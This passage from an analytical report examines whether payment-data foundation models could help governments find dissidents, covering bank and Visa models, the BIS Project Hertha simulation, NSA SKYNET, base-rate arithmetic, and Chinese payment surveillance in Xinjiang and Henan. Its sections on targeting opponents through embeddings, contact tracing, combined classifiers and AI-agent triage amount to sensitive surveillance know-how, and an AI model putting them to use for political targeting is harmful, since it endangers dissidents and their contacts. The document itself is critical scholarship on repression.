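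A slower method, which takes between 12 hours and a few days, also adjusts a small part of the network. With the largest model, it improved on the quick version by about 2% to 68%, depending on the task. The adjusted model beat Revolut's existing systems on all six main tasks. The gain was large for credit scoring, where AUC rose by 12%, but small for predicting which customers would be profitable. Revolut publishes only relative changes, so outsiders cannot tell how accurate any of these predictions are.

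PRAGMA did badly at detecting money laundering. The quick version scored 47% below Revolut's existing system on a measure that combines precision and recall. Ostroukhov and colleagues attribute this partly to PRAGMA processing each customer's history in isolation, whereas the existing system also uses links between customers. The same weakness would matter for detecting political movements, which are also networks of people who pay one another.

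### Models from Visa, Ant and an independent researcher

Visa's models use data on cards from every bank that issues them. For *TREASURE*, Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict a card's next transaction and signals such as whether the current one will be approved. The network improved detection of abnormal behaviour by 111% over the systems Visa was using, and other Visa models can reuse its embeddings. *TransactionGPT* (2025), also from Visa, generates whole sequences of future payments and beat the company's existing model by 22% on a measure of anomaly detection.

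*Enhancing Foundation Models in Transaction Understanding with LLM-based Sentence Embeddings* (2026), a follow-up to TREASURE, reports that the original network predicted the city of a card's next payment correctly 85% of the time, the merchant category 41% of the time and the exact merchant 8% of the time. Most people shop where they live, so a rule that always guessed the city of the last payment might also predict the next city well.

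*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Ant International, a payments company whose businesses include AlipayHK in Hong Kong. The model combines each customer's payment history with a graph of that customer's connections to other users. In a trial on live card payments between June and October 2026, it reduced losses by 38% compared with one of Ant's existing systems. When each system flagged the 0.5% of payments it rated riskiest, the new one caught 30% of the bad payments and the old one caught 7%.

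Their results on labelled examples matter more for political uses. AlipayHK had only 732 known bad payments to train on. After pretraining on other payment data, the network needed only a tenth of these, about 73, to catch 28% of the bad payments by flagging the 0.5% of payments it ranked as most suspicious. Without pretraining, the same network caught 10%, even with all 732. The great majority of the payments the pretrained network ranked highly were still legitimate.

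Foundation models don't always beat simpler methods. In *EventGPT*, Burakov (2026) trained an open model on public data from 100,224 bank clients and used it to predict which products they would buy. A linear model using its embeddings had an average AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.808 for a conventional model using 114 hand-built inputs. Combining the embeddings with those inputs raised the conventional model's score by less than 0.02.

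EventGPT did better at predicting who would make a certain kind of payment for the first time in the next month, a task that needed no labelled examples. Its AUC ranged from 0.79 to 0.92 across five kinds of payment, but a simple table of which payments tend to follow which scored between 0.79 and 0.88.

### What it would take to aim one at dissidents

The published tests of these models cover fraud, credit, marketing and similar commercial problems. None has a political target, so any claim about finding dissidents with the models is an extrapolation.

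The technical work would be small if the company cooperated. Officials could provide a list of known opposition members, the company could look up their embeddings, and an analyst could fit the linear model within a few hours. Ant's results suggest that the list might need only a few dozen names. But opponents of the government may be harder to identify than people who use stolen cards, whose common aim shapes their payments. A retired teacher and a student who both oppose the government may have little in common in how they spend.

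Police could not download one of these models and run it on another bank's data. Burakov notes that Nubank, Revolut and Visa have not released theirs. Even if they did, another institution would have to train its own model, because each company's model uses that company's labels for events. A state that had gathered the records could do this, since the computing power is much easier to get than the records. EventGPT took about two hours to train on one graphics processor, and the largest version of PRAGMA took roughly two weeks on 32 of them.

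A language model can make up for a shortage of labelled examples because it already has general knowledge about what purchases suggest. *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (2026) describes a bank's marketing system in which a language model interprets each purchase pattern. The bank applies that interpretation to every customer who fits the pattern, so the cost of using the model doesn't depend on the number of customers. The paper acknowledges that this resembles an attack in which someone infers private facts from the same records. Getting the model to infer political leanings instead of shopping interests might require only a change to its instructions, though its answers could be little better than stereotypes.

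Embeddings are also poorly suited to finding a single revealing act, because one €10 donation may leave little trace in a summary of several thousand events. To keep its vocabulary manageable, TREASURE gives rare merchants a shared identifier, so a small banned charity could end up under the same label as thousands of little-used shops. A search for the charity's account number in the original records would still find every donor.

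## Whether a model can find dissenters nobody suspected

No published experiment appears to have searched payment records for dissidents. The closest case with measured results is money laundering, because launderers, like members of a banned movement, are rare, work with others and try to look ordinary, and banks already search all their customers for them. The most useful public figures come from Project Hertha, the simulation by the BIS and the Bank of England.

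### What Project Hertha measured

BIS had to simulate money launderers because no real database identifies all of them, including those never caught. The researchers trained a model on anonymised bank records and used it to generate a year of payments by artificial customers of eight artificial banks. They then added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, based on published reports and expert advice. In one type, many accounts send money to a single account, whose holder withdraws it abroad. In all, 1% of the accounts and 0.04% of the transactions were illicit.

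The researchers trained classifiers on the first nine months of data, with labelled examples of seven types of scheme, and tested them on the last three months. The other three types were new to the classifiers. Each bank had full data on its own customers. The payment system had data on transfers between all the banks, but only the time, amount, purpose and coded identities of the two parties. Each classifier flagged the 1% of accounts it rated riskiest.

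| Share of illicit accounts found | Known types of scheme | New types | All types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | 52% | 33% | 44% |
| Payment system alone | 48% | 31% | 39% |
| Banks using the payment system's scores | 57% | 41% | 49% |
| Payment system without labelled examples | 8% | 5% | 6% |

About 1% of the accounts were illicit and each classifier flagged 1%, so precision roughly equaled recall. Banks working alone found 44% of the illicit accounts, so roughly 56% of the accounts they flagged were innocent.

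The bottom row is the closest match for a government looking for a kind of opponent it has never caught. Without labelled examples, the software looks for accounts that differ from the rest. It did better than random choice, which would have found 1% of the illicit accounts, but 92–95% of its flags were wrong. Many honest people have unusual finances, such as someone who has just sold a house. Transaction foundation models reduce the number of labelled examples a classifier needs, but the classifier still needs some.

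A stricter cut-off produces fewer false flags but misses more illicit accounts. When the payment system flagged only the 500 accounts it rated riskiest, or 0.2% of the total, 5% of the flags were false. These figures imply that the test covered about 250,000 accounts, some 2,500 of them illicit, so the system found about a fifth of the illicit accounts. At a looser cut-off it found 51% of them, but 73% of the accounts it flagged were innocent.

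### When the target is one person in 10,000

Political organisers are probably much rarer than the launderers in Hertha. Suppose 5,000 of a country's 50 million people are organisers, and the police have a classifier as good as Hertha's at the looser cut-off.

Hertha's figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 1.4%. Out of every 100,000 accounts, 1,000 were illicit and the classifier caught 510 of them. If those 510 were 27% of the flagged accounts, the classifier also flagged about 1,380 of the 99,000 innocent ones. The table applies these rates, and those for the stricter cut-off, to the imaginary country. Its last row covers a search of only 20,000 contacts of known activists, including 2,000 organisers.

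| Search | Organisers flagged | Other people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 million people, looser cut-off | 2,550 | about 700,000 | 0.4% |
| All 50 million people, stricter cut-off | 950 | about 5,000 | 16% |
| 20,000 contacts of known activists, looser cut-off | 1,020 | about 250 | 80% |

These rates are for money laundering, and a model would probably do worse at finding dissenters. Laundering consists of moving money, whereas people can organise a protest without paying anyone. BIS also knew which of the accounts it used for training were involved in laundering, and real investigators don't have such complete information. According to reports that BIS cites, up to 95% of the alerts in many banks' systems are false. On the other hand, the police could use names, addresses and outside files, none of which Hertha's payment system had.

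The stricter cut-off might be useful to a secret police force. It would produce a list of about 6,000 people, one in six of them an organiser. That list would be too inaccurate for arrests but short enough to investigate. The result is uncertain, though, because it relies on a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, estimated from only about 25 false alarms in Hertha's simulated data.

### A search of 55 million phones

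The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried a similar search on a real population, using phone records. *SKYNET*, a 2012 set of slides that Edward Snowden later leaked, describes a hunt for couriers working for al-Qaeda's leaders. Analysts had the phones of seven known couriers and records of about 55 million phones in Pakistan. They looked for strangers who travelled and used their phones much as the couriers did, and deliberately did not trace the couriers' calls.

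To test the method, the analysts hid each of the seven phones in turn, trained a random forest on the others, and checked whether it could pick out the hidden one from 100,000 phones chosen at random. At a cut-off that missed half the couriers, the false-alarm rate was 0.18%, or about 99,000 of the 55 million phones. When they added labelled examples from older intelligence reports about couriers, the rate fell to 0.008%, or about 4,400 phones. Both rates are rough because there were so few known couriers.

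Nobody knew how many couriers there were, so the NSA could not measure what share of the flagged phones belonged to couriers. If there were 100 unknown couriers and the classifier found half of them, that share would have been about 1%.

When the NSA compared the ranking with its existing surveillance, it found that it was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones. A random 500 would have included fewer than one. The classifier was therefore good at giving high scores to people the agency already suspected, but the comparison doesn't show whether the classifier could identify suspects the agency didn't know about.

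The highest-scoring traveller between Peshawar and Lahore was probably Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. Zaidan denied belonging to al-Qaeda, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist Al Qaeda Member* (2015). He already had a number on a US watch list, so the program did not discover a new suspect here either. A reporter who visits militants travels much as a courier does, and a model using payment records would probably mistake a dissident's lawyer for a dissident in the same way.

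### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian call the trade-off between flagging innocent people and missing real opponents "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". They argue that better AI can shift this trade-off but not eliminate it, because opponents are rare, citizens adapt and officials distort the data.

Their conclusion that no amount of processing power can change the base-rate arithmetic is too strong. AI cannot make opponents more common, but a better classifier can have a lower false-alarm rate. The NSA cut its rate to less than a twentieth of its earlier level by adding labelled examples.

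A better argument is that people can adapt. Once they learn which payments the police look for, they can use cash or ask a cousin to pay. Hertha gives some idea of how much this could hurt detection, since the banks' recall fell from 52% on known types of scheme to 33% on new ones. Dissidents could probably lower recall further, because the new types resembled the old ones. One, for example, involved new accounts, sudden changes in behaviour and dealings with risky countries, all of which were warning signs of a type of scheme the classifiers had trained on.

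Newer models also recover some of the loss. BIS tested a neural network designed for tables of data, which raised the payment system's average precision on new schemes from 0.10 to 0.23. (Average precision summarises precision across all cut-offs, and a perfect score is 1.)

Trying to avoid surveillance can also attract attention. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees in Xinjiang, the north-western Chinese region where the government has interned Uyghurs and other Muslims on a huge scale. The reasons for detention included going "off grid", for instance by repeatedly switching off a phone. A person who suddenly stops using a payment app might stand out too, although many people in most countries still have innocent reasons to use cash.

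Distorted data may be the hardest problem to fix. Eddie Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* describes an experiment on Chinese censorship in which AI censors became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises. As the Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains, people under heavy repression censor themselves and use coded language, so they produce fewer useful examples. More data did not easily solve the problem, though data from free countries helped. Such data would probably help a payment classifier less, because people abroad write freely about Chinese politics, but their bank records reveal little about what a dissident in China buys.

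Officials can also mislabel the cases used to train a model. An official who worked with Xinjiang's policing system told Human Rights Watch that arrest quotas had led the police to detain drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours, and to accuse them of extremism. A classifier trained on those cases would learn to flag people like them. Money laundering investigators can check whether the money came from a crime, but there is often no such test for disloyalty, and a frightened detainee may confess to it even if the accusation is false.

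Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that the dilemma makes governments swing between harsh and loose control. Their main example is China's zero-Covid policy, which officials enforced rigidly for nearly three years and then abruptly relaxed after protests in November 2022. The policy is weak evidence about searching for dissidents, because the health codes mostly restricted people for infection risk and everyone could see their own code. A secret ranking of bank customers would restrict nobody until the police acted on it.

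### Starting from people the police already know

The simplest response to the dilemma is to search fewer people, as in the last row of the table on the imaginary country, which covers only the activists' contacts. One in ten of these contacts is an organiser, a thousand times the rate in the whole population. Among them, the classifier raises precision from 10% to 80%.

Most of that advantage comes from the list of contacts, which the police can compile without machine learning. If they know 200 activists and each has exchanged money with 100 people, a search of the account histories produces up to 20,000 names. BIS calls this approach tracing, distinguishes it from the prediction that Hertha tested, and suggests testing it in future. Investigators already trace cryptocurrency payments widely. A classifier helps by ranking the names, since most people who exchange money with an activist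 are relatives, landlords, plumbers and the like.

The advantage shrinks as the search extends to contacts of contacts. If each of the 20,000 contacts also has 100 contacts, the next list could contain two million people. Even if that list included all 5,000 organisers, the classifier's precision would be about 8%.

Tracing also misses organisers who have no financial link to a known activist. In the example, 3,000 of the 5,000 organisers are outside the first list of contacts, and a movement that kept its groups separate and used cash could keep even more off it. Tracing is therefore a convincing way to uncover a network once the police know part of it, but it doesn't help them find one they know nothing about.

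Xinjiang's system seems to have relied heavily on connections. Human Rights Watch found that it flagged most people on the leaked list for their relationships or communications, or for being related to, travelling with or staying with someone suspicious. About 10% of the detainees were held for "terrorism" or "extremism", and roughly four in five of these were on the list because they were related to someone the authorities accused of such things.

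### Joining payments to other records

Police who cannot narrow the search in advance might combine several kinds of data. Suppose they have a second classifier, for phone records, that is exactly as accurate as the one for payments, and they investigate only the people whom both flag. If the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, k such sources give a precision of

rᵏb / (rᵏb + fᵏ(1 − b)),

where r is the recall, f the false-alarm rate and b the base rate. With Hertha's looser cut-off, two sources would flag 1,300 organisers and about 9,700 other people, for a precision of 12%. Three would flag about 660 organisers and 135 others, for a precision of 83%. The price is that the police now miss 87% of the organisers.

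In practice, classifiers that use different records tend to make mistakes about the same people. Zaidan's work as a reporter explained both the travel and the calls that led the NSA's program to flag him. An aid worker or a defence lawyer might look like an organiser in every database, so adding a third or fourth source would not clear them. The gain from joining records would therefore be smaller than the formula suggests, though probably still large.

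AI has already made it cheaper to link scattered clues about a person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tested whether AI agents, language models that can carry out a series of steps on their own, could identify the people behind anonymous writing. In two groups of Reddit users, the agents identified 25–52% of the people, and 72–90% of their identifications were correct. Given anonymous interviews with 33 scientists, an agent named 11 and was apparently right about nine.

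Those agents could help the police unmask the anonymous author of a critical post, whose payments they could then examine. That author has already revealed an opinion, but a classifier meant to find unsuspected dissenters has to infer one from payment records that may contain nothing about it.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks a powerful future AI that could read all electronic communications might be able to list everyone who disagrees with the government, even people who never say so (*The Adolescence of Technology*). Payments would be only a small part of what such a system read. His forecast is plausible for people who reveal their views indirectly in thousands of messages, but much less so for a cautious person who keeps politics out of every message and pays for nothing political.

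### Using AI agents for the follow-up checks

Human checks can correct a classifier's mistakes, but Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the checks also remove its speed, because alerts pile up while analysts work through them. Spending an hour on each of the 700,000 people flagged in the example would occupy about 400 officers for a year, which many governments could afford. Spending a day on each would occupy more than 3,000.

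AI agents could cut this cost by reading the files, but it is less certain how well they would judge them. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tested language models on sorting money-laundering alerts and scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. A language model working alone scored 0.41, worse than conventional classifiers. When the software also retrieved relevant evidence and checked the model's answers, the score rose to 0.62, with a recall of 75%. These figures imply a precision of about 53%, so nearly half the alerts it picked out were false. Newer models may do better.

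Most of the improvement came from giving the model more evidence. An agent that rereads the payments that triggered an alert would therefore add little. It would need new evidence, such as the person's messages or travel, so this reply depends partly on the police having already linked their records.

Some checks also happen face to face. The official in Xinjiang told Human Rights Watch that officers had more checks than they could do seriously. They would visit someone the system had lost track of, ask a leading question such as whether the person had just been working in the fields, and record that everything was fine. The official was unsure whether they did this out of conscience or tiredness. An AI agent could make such evasion harder by comparing the person's answer with their phone's location and reporting the officer, but someone would still have to visit the house.

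AI agents therefore weaken the argument about cost considerably. They weaken the argument about accuracy less, because an agent still has to decide which innocent-looking facts amount to disloyalty, and perhaps nobody knows the right answer.

### Accepting the false alarms

Anastasopoulos and Lian assume that mistakes hurt the government. Whether they do depends on what it does with the people it flags. If the police quietly monitor 5,000 innocent people, those people can't resent it unless they find out. If the government froze 700,000 bank accounts, the account holders would notice and could resent it.

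Some governments also accept obvious mistakes. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists obtained secret bulletins about the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which collects data on Xinjiang's residents and lists suspicious people for the police. The platform listed 24,412 names in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of these people to internment camps and formally arrested another 706. They placed another 2,096 under preventive surveillance, according to The Irish Times' *China Cables*, and were temporarily unable to detain 5,508.

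These numbers don't measure the system's precision, because the police largely treated a flag as a reason for detention. Human Rights Watch concluded that the system had flagged the vast majority of people on its leaked list for lawful, non-violent behaviour. Even in cases labelled terrorism or extremism, the authorities did not allege that the detainees had committed or plotted violence.

Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told ICIJ that the apparent randomness was part of how state terror works, since people never know when they are in danger. Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that people who see the innocent punished learn that obedience will not protect them. Both effects can occur at once, and which is stronger depends partly on how people behave when they believe the state is watching.

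A government with enough camps and police can resolve the calibration dilemma by tolerating false alarms, but it gives up precision. It could detain many of its real opponents simply by detaining a large share of a suspect population, and a cruder list would work almost as well. Mass detention would also be hard to repeat across a whole country. The Uyghurs number nearly 11 million in a country of 1.4 billion, most of them Han Chinese. A government that detained its majority on this scale would rely on officers whose own families were on the lists.

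## What is known about China's payment data and the police

The average person in China makes nearly a thousand mobile payments a year. iResearch's *2025年中国第三方支付行业研究报告* (2026), a market study of the payment industry, estimates that people made 1.39 trillion mobile payments in 2025, worth 197.5 trillion yuan (about 28 trillion dollars). Most go through two apps, Alipay and WeChat Pay. Mobile apps handled most of the money spent in Chinese shops in 2025, compared with a global average of 37%, according to Caixin Global's *China leads world in mobile payment uptake as Asia drives growth* (2026). The often-repeated figure of 93% for the two apps' share of mobile payments comes from an older CGAP study. iResearch still puts only two companies in its top tier but gives no percentages.

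Nearly all of these payments can be traced to a named person. Since 2010, anyone buying a Chinese phone number has had to show an identity document, and the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 made real-name registration a general rule for online services, as Deng, Demes and Chen explain in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*. The payment apps also check identity documents.

Many street vendors and small shops avoid fees by taking money through a personal QR code, so the records show a sale as a transfer between two private people. iResearch puts these payments at 23 trillion yuan in 2025, or 17.6% of all mobile transfers. A program that looked for unusual links between people would have to distinguish a donation to a dissident from ordinary purchases.

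### The clearing house and the central bank

NetsUnion is the clearing house between the apps and the banks. When a customer pays from a bank account through Alipay or any other payment app, the instruction passes through NetsUnion, which receives a record of it. NetsUnion handled 320 billion payments in the third quarter of 2025, or about 3.5 billion a day, according to the People's Bank of China's payment statistics (*2025年第三季度支付体系运行总体情况*). Payment companies reported 338 billion online payments over the same period. The two totals use different definitions, but they suggest that most app payments involve a bank account and so pass through NetsUnion.

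NetsUnion does not process payments made entirely between WeChat balances. The record of such a payment stays with Tencent, WeChat's owner, along with the chat in which the two users arranged it.

Banks and payment companies must also report large payments to China's financial intelligence unit, which belongs to the central bank, even when the payments don't look suspicious. Rules from 2017 set the threshold for an individual at 50,000 yuan in cash, 500,000 yuan for a transfer within China and 200,000 yuan for a transfer abroad. Most donations to a political cause would fall far below these amounts, so they would be reported to the unit only if a bank or payment company found them suspicious.

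### The digital yuan and managed anonymity

The People's Bank of China has been testing a digital currency, the e-CNY or digital yuan, since late 2019. It supplies the currency to banks and other approved companies, which give customers wallets. Central bank officials promise "managed anonymity", which hides small payments from merchants and other users but lets the authorities trace them.

The digital yuan has four types of wallet. The simplest requires only a phone number, and in 2021 it could hold up to 10,000 yuan and pay out up to 2,000 at a time and 5,000 a day, according to Caixin Global's *China's digital yuan wallet designed to meet everyone's needs* (2021). Customers who want higher limits have to supply more information, such as a photo and an identity number.

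Mu Changchun, who headed the central bank's digital currency institute, called phone-number wallets "completely anonymous" to the central bank and the wallet's operator, because data protection law stops phone companies from telling them who owns the number. DigiChina's *'Controllable Anonymity' or 'Managed Anonymity' (可控匿名) and China's Digital Yuan* (2022) explains what this means in practice. The table uses the example of someone who pays 30 yuan for lunch.

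| Who | What they learn about the lunch |
|---|---|
| The café | That 30 yuan arrived, without the payer's details |
| The wallet's operator, usually a bank | The payment and the phone number, but no name |
| The phone company | The name behind the number, but nothing about the payment |
| The police | All of it, once they have asked the operator and the phone company |

It is harder to establish how much the central bank sees, because its officials have described it differently. In 2020 the deputy governor Fan Yifei said, in a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, that the bank would hold all the information and "employ big data, AI, and other technology to analyze transaction data". He named money laundering, terrorist financing and tax evasion as the targets. In 2022 the governor, Yi Gang, said that the bank processed only information on transactions between institutions, according to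 the news site Forkast. The design may have changed, or Yi may have been describing routine processing while Fan was describing what the bank could do. A slide presentation on the IMF's website (2023) lists "big data analysis and risk monitoring" as part of managed anonymity.

Since 1 January 2026, the e-CNY in a bank's wallets has been a debt of that bank, like an ordinary deposit. The central bank's governor, Pan Gongsheng, confirmed this in an October speech reported in China Daily's *China upgrades e-CNY infrastructure for digital deposit era* (2026). Banks must hold reserves against these e-CNY balances and pay interest on them, and deposit insurance covers them. A central bank digital currency is by definition a claim on the central bank, so most e-CNY no longer strictly qualifies as one.

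The new rules moved the debt to the banks, but the state still does most of the record-keeping. *Deputy Governor of the PBC Explains in Detail* (Lu, 2025) describes "one global ledger" for the whole system and direct data connections that give regulators information in real time, with AI to help identify risks. Lu presents these as tools against financial crime and instability. Only real-name wallets earn interest, which gives people a weak reason to identify themselves. At the 0.05% that big Chinese banks paid on current accounts in 2025, a balance of 10,000 yuan earns five yuan a year.

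For now, the state can learn little about daily life from e-CNY payments. In September 2026 people and businesses made 99.67 million of them, worth 1.87 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China upgrades digital yuan system to expand payment, smart contract services* (2026). Payment companies handle about 1,100 payments for every e-CNY payment. The average e-CNY payment was nearly 19,000 yuan, so much of the money probably moved between companies, banks and government offices. Alipay's records would be more useful for tracing an activist's bus trips.

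### How the police obtain payment data

The simplest way for the police to get payment data is to start with a named suspect. Chinese law allows them to look up and freeze a suspect's deposits and transfers while investigating a crime. This requires approval from the head of a police department at county level or above, but not from a judge. The Counter-Terrorism Law gives a similar power over people suspected of terrorism, a word the authorities apply very broadly in Xinjiang.

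Mu told a conference that the central bank would need a warrant to link a phone-number e-CNY wallet to a person (Ledger Insights' *Digital yuan's anonymity is misunderstood, says China's digital currency leader*). A warrant would protect users if an independent court decided whether to grant it. Elsewhere, Mu described a procedure in which the central bank reports suspicious wallets to the police, who then ask the phone company or a bank for the holder's name.

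Police began tracing e-CNY payments before any law set limits on the practice. From November 2021, officers in Inner Mongolia, Jiangsu and Henan traced digital yuan in fraud and money-laundering cases, while Mu said that China still needed a law on when the authorities could query or freeze a wallet (Forkast). Tang reports in *China's digital yuan* that Mu promised clear laws on monitoring in July 2022. Lu's long account of the 2026 rules covers reserves, interest and supervision but not limits on the police.

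Police can also get user data from the companies that collect it. Deng and colleagues write that the Cybersecurity Law legalised this access, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. Weber concludes in *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*, a report for the US-funded National Endowment for Democracy, that the authorities could already requisition data from Alipay fairly easily. Weber expects a state digital currency mainly to make access easier, by delivering data instantly into government systems. If so, the e-CNY would help the police most with searches across the whole population, since asking a company about one suspect is already fairly easy.

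A law against phone and online fraud, in force since December 2022, requires police and regulators to run a system for instant account queries, emergency stops on payments and quick freezes. Telephone fraud is a serious problem in China, and victims have good reason to want transfers stopped within minutes. The same system would work on anyone whose name or account number an officer entered.

Some police forces combine these sources in "synthetic operations centres", which bring together case files, camera footage and internet users' data. Alibaba, the group from which Alipay grew, helped the police in Hangzhou set up the first one in 2013, and the model then spread across the country. Deng and colleagues describe Jiayuguan, a city in Gansu province, which assembled about 300 million pieces of data and reportedly used them to solve more than 460 fraud and theft cases and arrest more than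 30 people between 2017 and 2019. These were ordinary crimes, and the figures don't show how many of the cases the police would have solved without the data.

### The platform in Xinjiang

The police system outsiders know best is Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which produced the lists of people whom officials sent to camps. Human Rights Watch reported in 2018 that, according to official accounts, the platform drew on banking records as well as records of health, family planning and car ownership.

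A year later the organisation reverse-engineered the phone app that officers used to send information to the platform and receive orders from it. The app listed 36 types of people for special attention, including those who collected money for mosques with "enthusiasm". Officers entered much of the information after visiting people at home. Many of the checks followed fixed rules, such as flagging a driver who bought petrol for a car registered to someone else. This check was possible because drivers in Xinjiang had to show identity cards at petrol stations, which created a record even when they paid cash.

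The state's own descriptions are fairly good evidence that banking records went into the platform, but there is no evidence that the records made a difference. No published case appears to show the platform flagging a person because of a payment, and the leaked lists mostly give other reasons, above all a person's relatives and travel.

Payment records appear as evidence in individual cases. In 2013 Mayila Yakufu, a Uyghur woman, sent money to her parents in Australia to help them buy a house. A Chinese court later sentenced her to six and a half years in prison for financing terrorism, according to relatives abroad, who have shown journalists the bank records. Given these records, there is little doubt about the transfers or their purpose. How the police found out about them is unknown because the authorities have not published the verdict. But Yakufu had spent months in an internment camp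 before her conviction, so the police did not need her bank records to find her. They could have searched her account afterwards for something to charge her with.

That use requires no classifier. It requires years of stored records and a court that will accept a house deposit as terrorism.

### Purchasing papers, company claims and the social credit score

Most of what outsiders know about Chinese police technology comes from purchasing documents, which local governments publish when they invite bids. In 2017 Human Rights Watch studied documents on "police cloud" databases. One from Xuzhou, a city in Jiangsu, listed the purchase and transaction records of big e-commerce companies among the data the police obtained from outside suppliers. Documents from Tianjin described monitoring petitioners, who take complaints about local officials to higher authorities, and people with "extreme thoughts".

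Such papers are good evidence of what the police want. A signed contract is better evidence, because it shows that they spent money on it. Neither shows that the software works, or that officers use it once the supplier has left. In 2022 The New York Times described a document from Tianjin for software that scored petitioners on how likely they were to travel to Beijing. According to the document, the data would be used to train machine-learning models in the future, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a description of a working model.

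Suppliers also have reasons to exaggerate, as do some of the government's critics. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* asserts that neural networks have merged China's biometric, location and financial data into a single system that instantly finds patterns in citizens' behaviour. The article supports this with no document, witness or leak. The claim may be right about some cities, but nobody outside the system can tell from present evidence.

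Payment companies describe more modest uses of their own AI. iResearch lists fraud detection, customer service and personalised marketing among them. Ant's work on fraud shows that such models can perform well with few labelled examples, so the technical means exist in China. It is not publicly known whether anyone has used them for political purposes.

China has no national score that rates citizens' social credit, although foreign accounts often describe one that drops when someone buys the wrong thing. Deng and colleagues include "social credit systems that evaluate individuals' daily behavior" among the tools of Chinese surveillance, but the term "social credit" covers a loose collection of government files and blacklists, most of them about companies. The most severe for individuals is the courts' list of people who have not obeyed a judgment, usually an order to pay a debt. People on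 the list cannot buy plane or high-speed train tickets.

Some cities have tried scoring residents with points. In Rongcheng, in Shandong, residents started with 1,000 points and could gain or lose them, and the rewards were mostly small. Ant's Sesame Credit does use payment data, but it is a private company's score, which customers use for things like renting a bicycle without a deposit. The courts' blacklist is a better example of how the state controls people through purchases. Once a clerk adds someone's name to it, the ticket system blocks sales to that person.

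### No published accuracy

The Chinese authorities have not published, and no leak has revealed, the recall, precision or false-alarm rate of any system that searches payment records for political opponents. The available figures, such as the number of cases solved in Jiayuguan, cover what the police did but not how many people the software misclassified.

Outsiders also do not know whether the police can search Alipay's or WeChat Pay's records in bulk or must request them one account at a time. They do not know whether any police force has trained a classifier on the payments of known dissidents, or whether the central bank passes on names for political reasons when it looks for money launderers. Studies of outcomes such as Xu's comparison of Chinese counties cannot answer these questions because they measure the effect of surveillance systems as a whole.

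Two episodes in 2022 show some of what the state can do with data, although payment records were not the main tool in either.

### The depositors in Henan

In April 2022 several small rural banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Many of the customers lived elsewhere and had opened their accounts online. In June some of them traveled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. When they scanned the code required to enter public places there, their own health codes turned red. Red codes were meant for people at risk of spreading Covid, who had to quarantine. Other depositors had never left home, but their codes turned red after they scanned a picture of a Zhengzhou code that someone had sent them.

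Zhengzhou's own disciplinary commission confirmed that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, of whom 446 had come to the city and 871 had not, and it punished five officials. This is stronger evidence than Anastasopoulos and Lian imply by writing that officials "reportedly" did this.

The method was crude. Officials needed a list of the banks' customers and the power to change a code. They did not need to predict who would protest, because anyone who had lost access to their savings had a motive. They blocked every customer they could match to a code, and nearly two-thirds of those people were not in the city.

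In the short run it worked, and many depositors could not travel or had to go into quarantine. But the scandal spread across Chinese social media, partly because the misuse was easy to see. A person with a red code and no infection nearby could share their experience with hundreds of others in the same position. On 10 July, less than a month later, hundreds of depositors gathered outside the central bank's branch in Zhengzhou. Men in plain clothes beat some of them and broke up the protest. The next day the authorities announced that they would start repaying customers with smaller deposits.

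Control over data delayed the protest by a few weeks but caused a national embarrassment. The government ended the protest with violence and money. A less visible method might have worked better. Blocking depositors' train tickets one by one and blaming a technical fault would have been harder to expose than using a colour code that everyone had on their phones.

### The blank-paper protests

On 24 November 2022 a fire in an apartment block in Ürümqi, Xinjiang's capital, killed ten people. Many Chinese people blamed Covid barriers for trapping the residents. Within two days crowds were holding vigils in Shanghai, and protests followed in Beijing and other cities. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper, and some called for Xi Jinping to step down.

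By then the state had real-name registration for phones and payment apps, hundreds of millions of cameras, and grid workers in almost every neighbourhood, but the protests still started. Deng and colleagues conclude that grid management can identify local protests early but can hardly prevent people, especially the urban middle class, from rallying over a shared demand. Anastasopoulos and Lian likewise think that a system built to identify individuals struggled with a crowd that shared a grievance.

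Payment records would have been especially poor at warning of these protests. The crowds formed in a day or two, through chat messages and word of mouth, and needed only paper, candles and flowers, with no organisation to fund or buses to hire. The month before, a lone protester had hung banners attacking the "dictator" from Beijing's Sitong Bridge, days before a Communist Party congress, when security was at its tightest. One person buying cloth and paint would not stand out in payment records.

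These failures are easier to see than the successes. If surveillance frightened someone out of organising a march in 2021, or led to a quiet visit from the police, there was no march to count. Survey experiments in China have tested some of that fear directly. The protests show only that the system could not prevent sudden, widely shared protest. The government relaxed its Covid rules within two weeks, which suggests that it took the protests seriously, though the cost of the lockdowns and the spread of the virus also pushed it to relax them.

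Data was more useful to the police after the protests. Protesters in Beijing and Shanghai described calls from officers who knew that their phones had been near a demonstration, and lawyers who advised them also suspected that the police had this information. Police detained some participants weeks later, after the crowds had gone and foreign attention had moved on. Phone locations and camera footage seem to have been enough to identify them. Officers could also have searched by place and time for accounts that had paid for flowers near the Shanghai vigil, but no public report shows that they did.

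## Cases where payment records led the state to individuals

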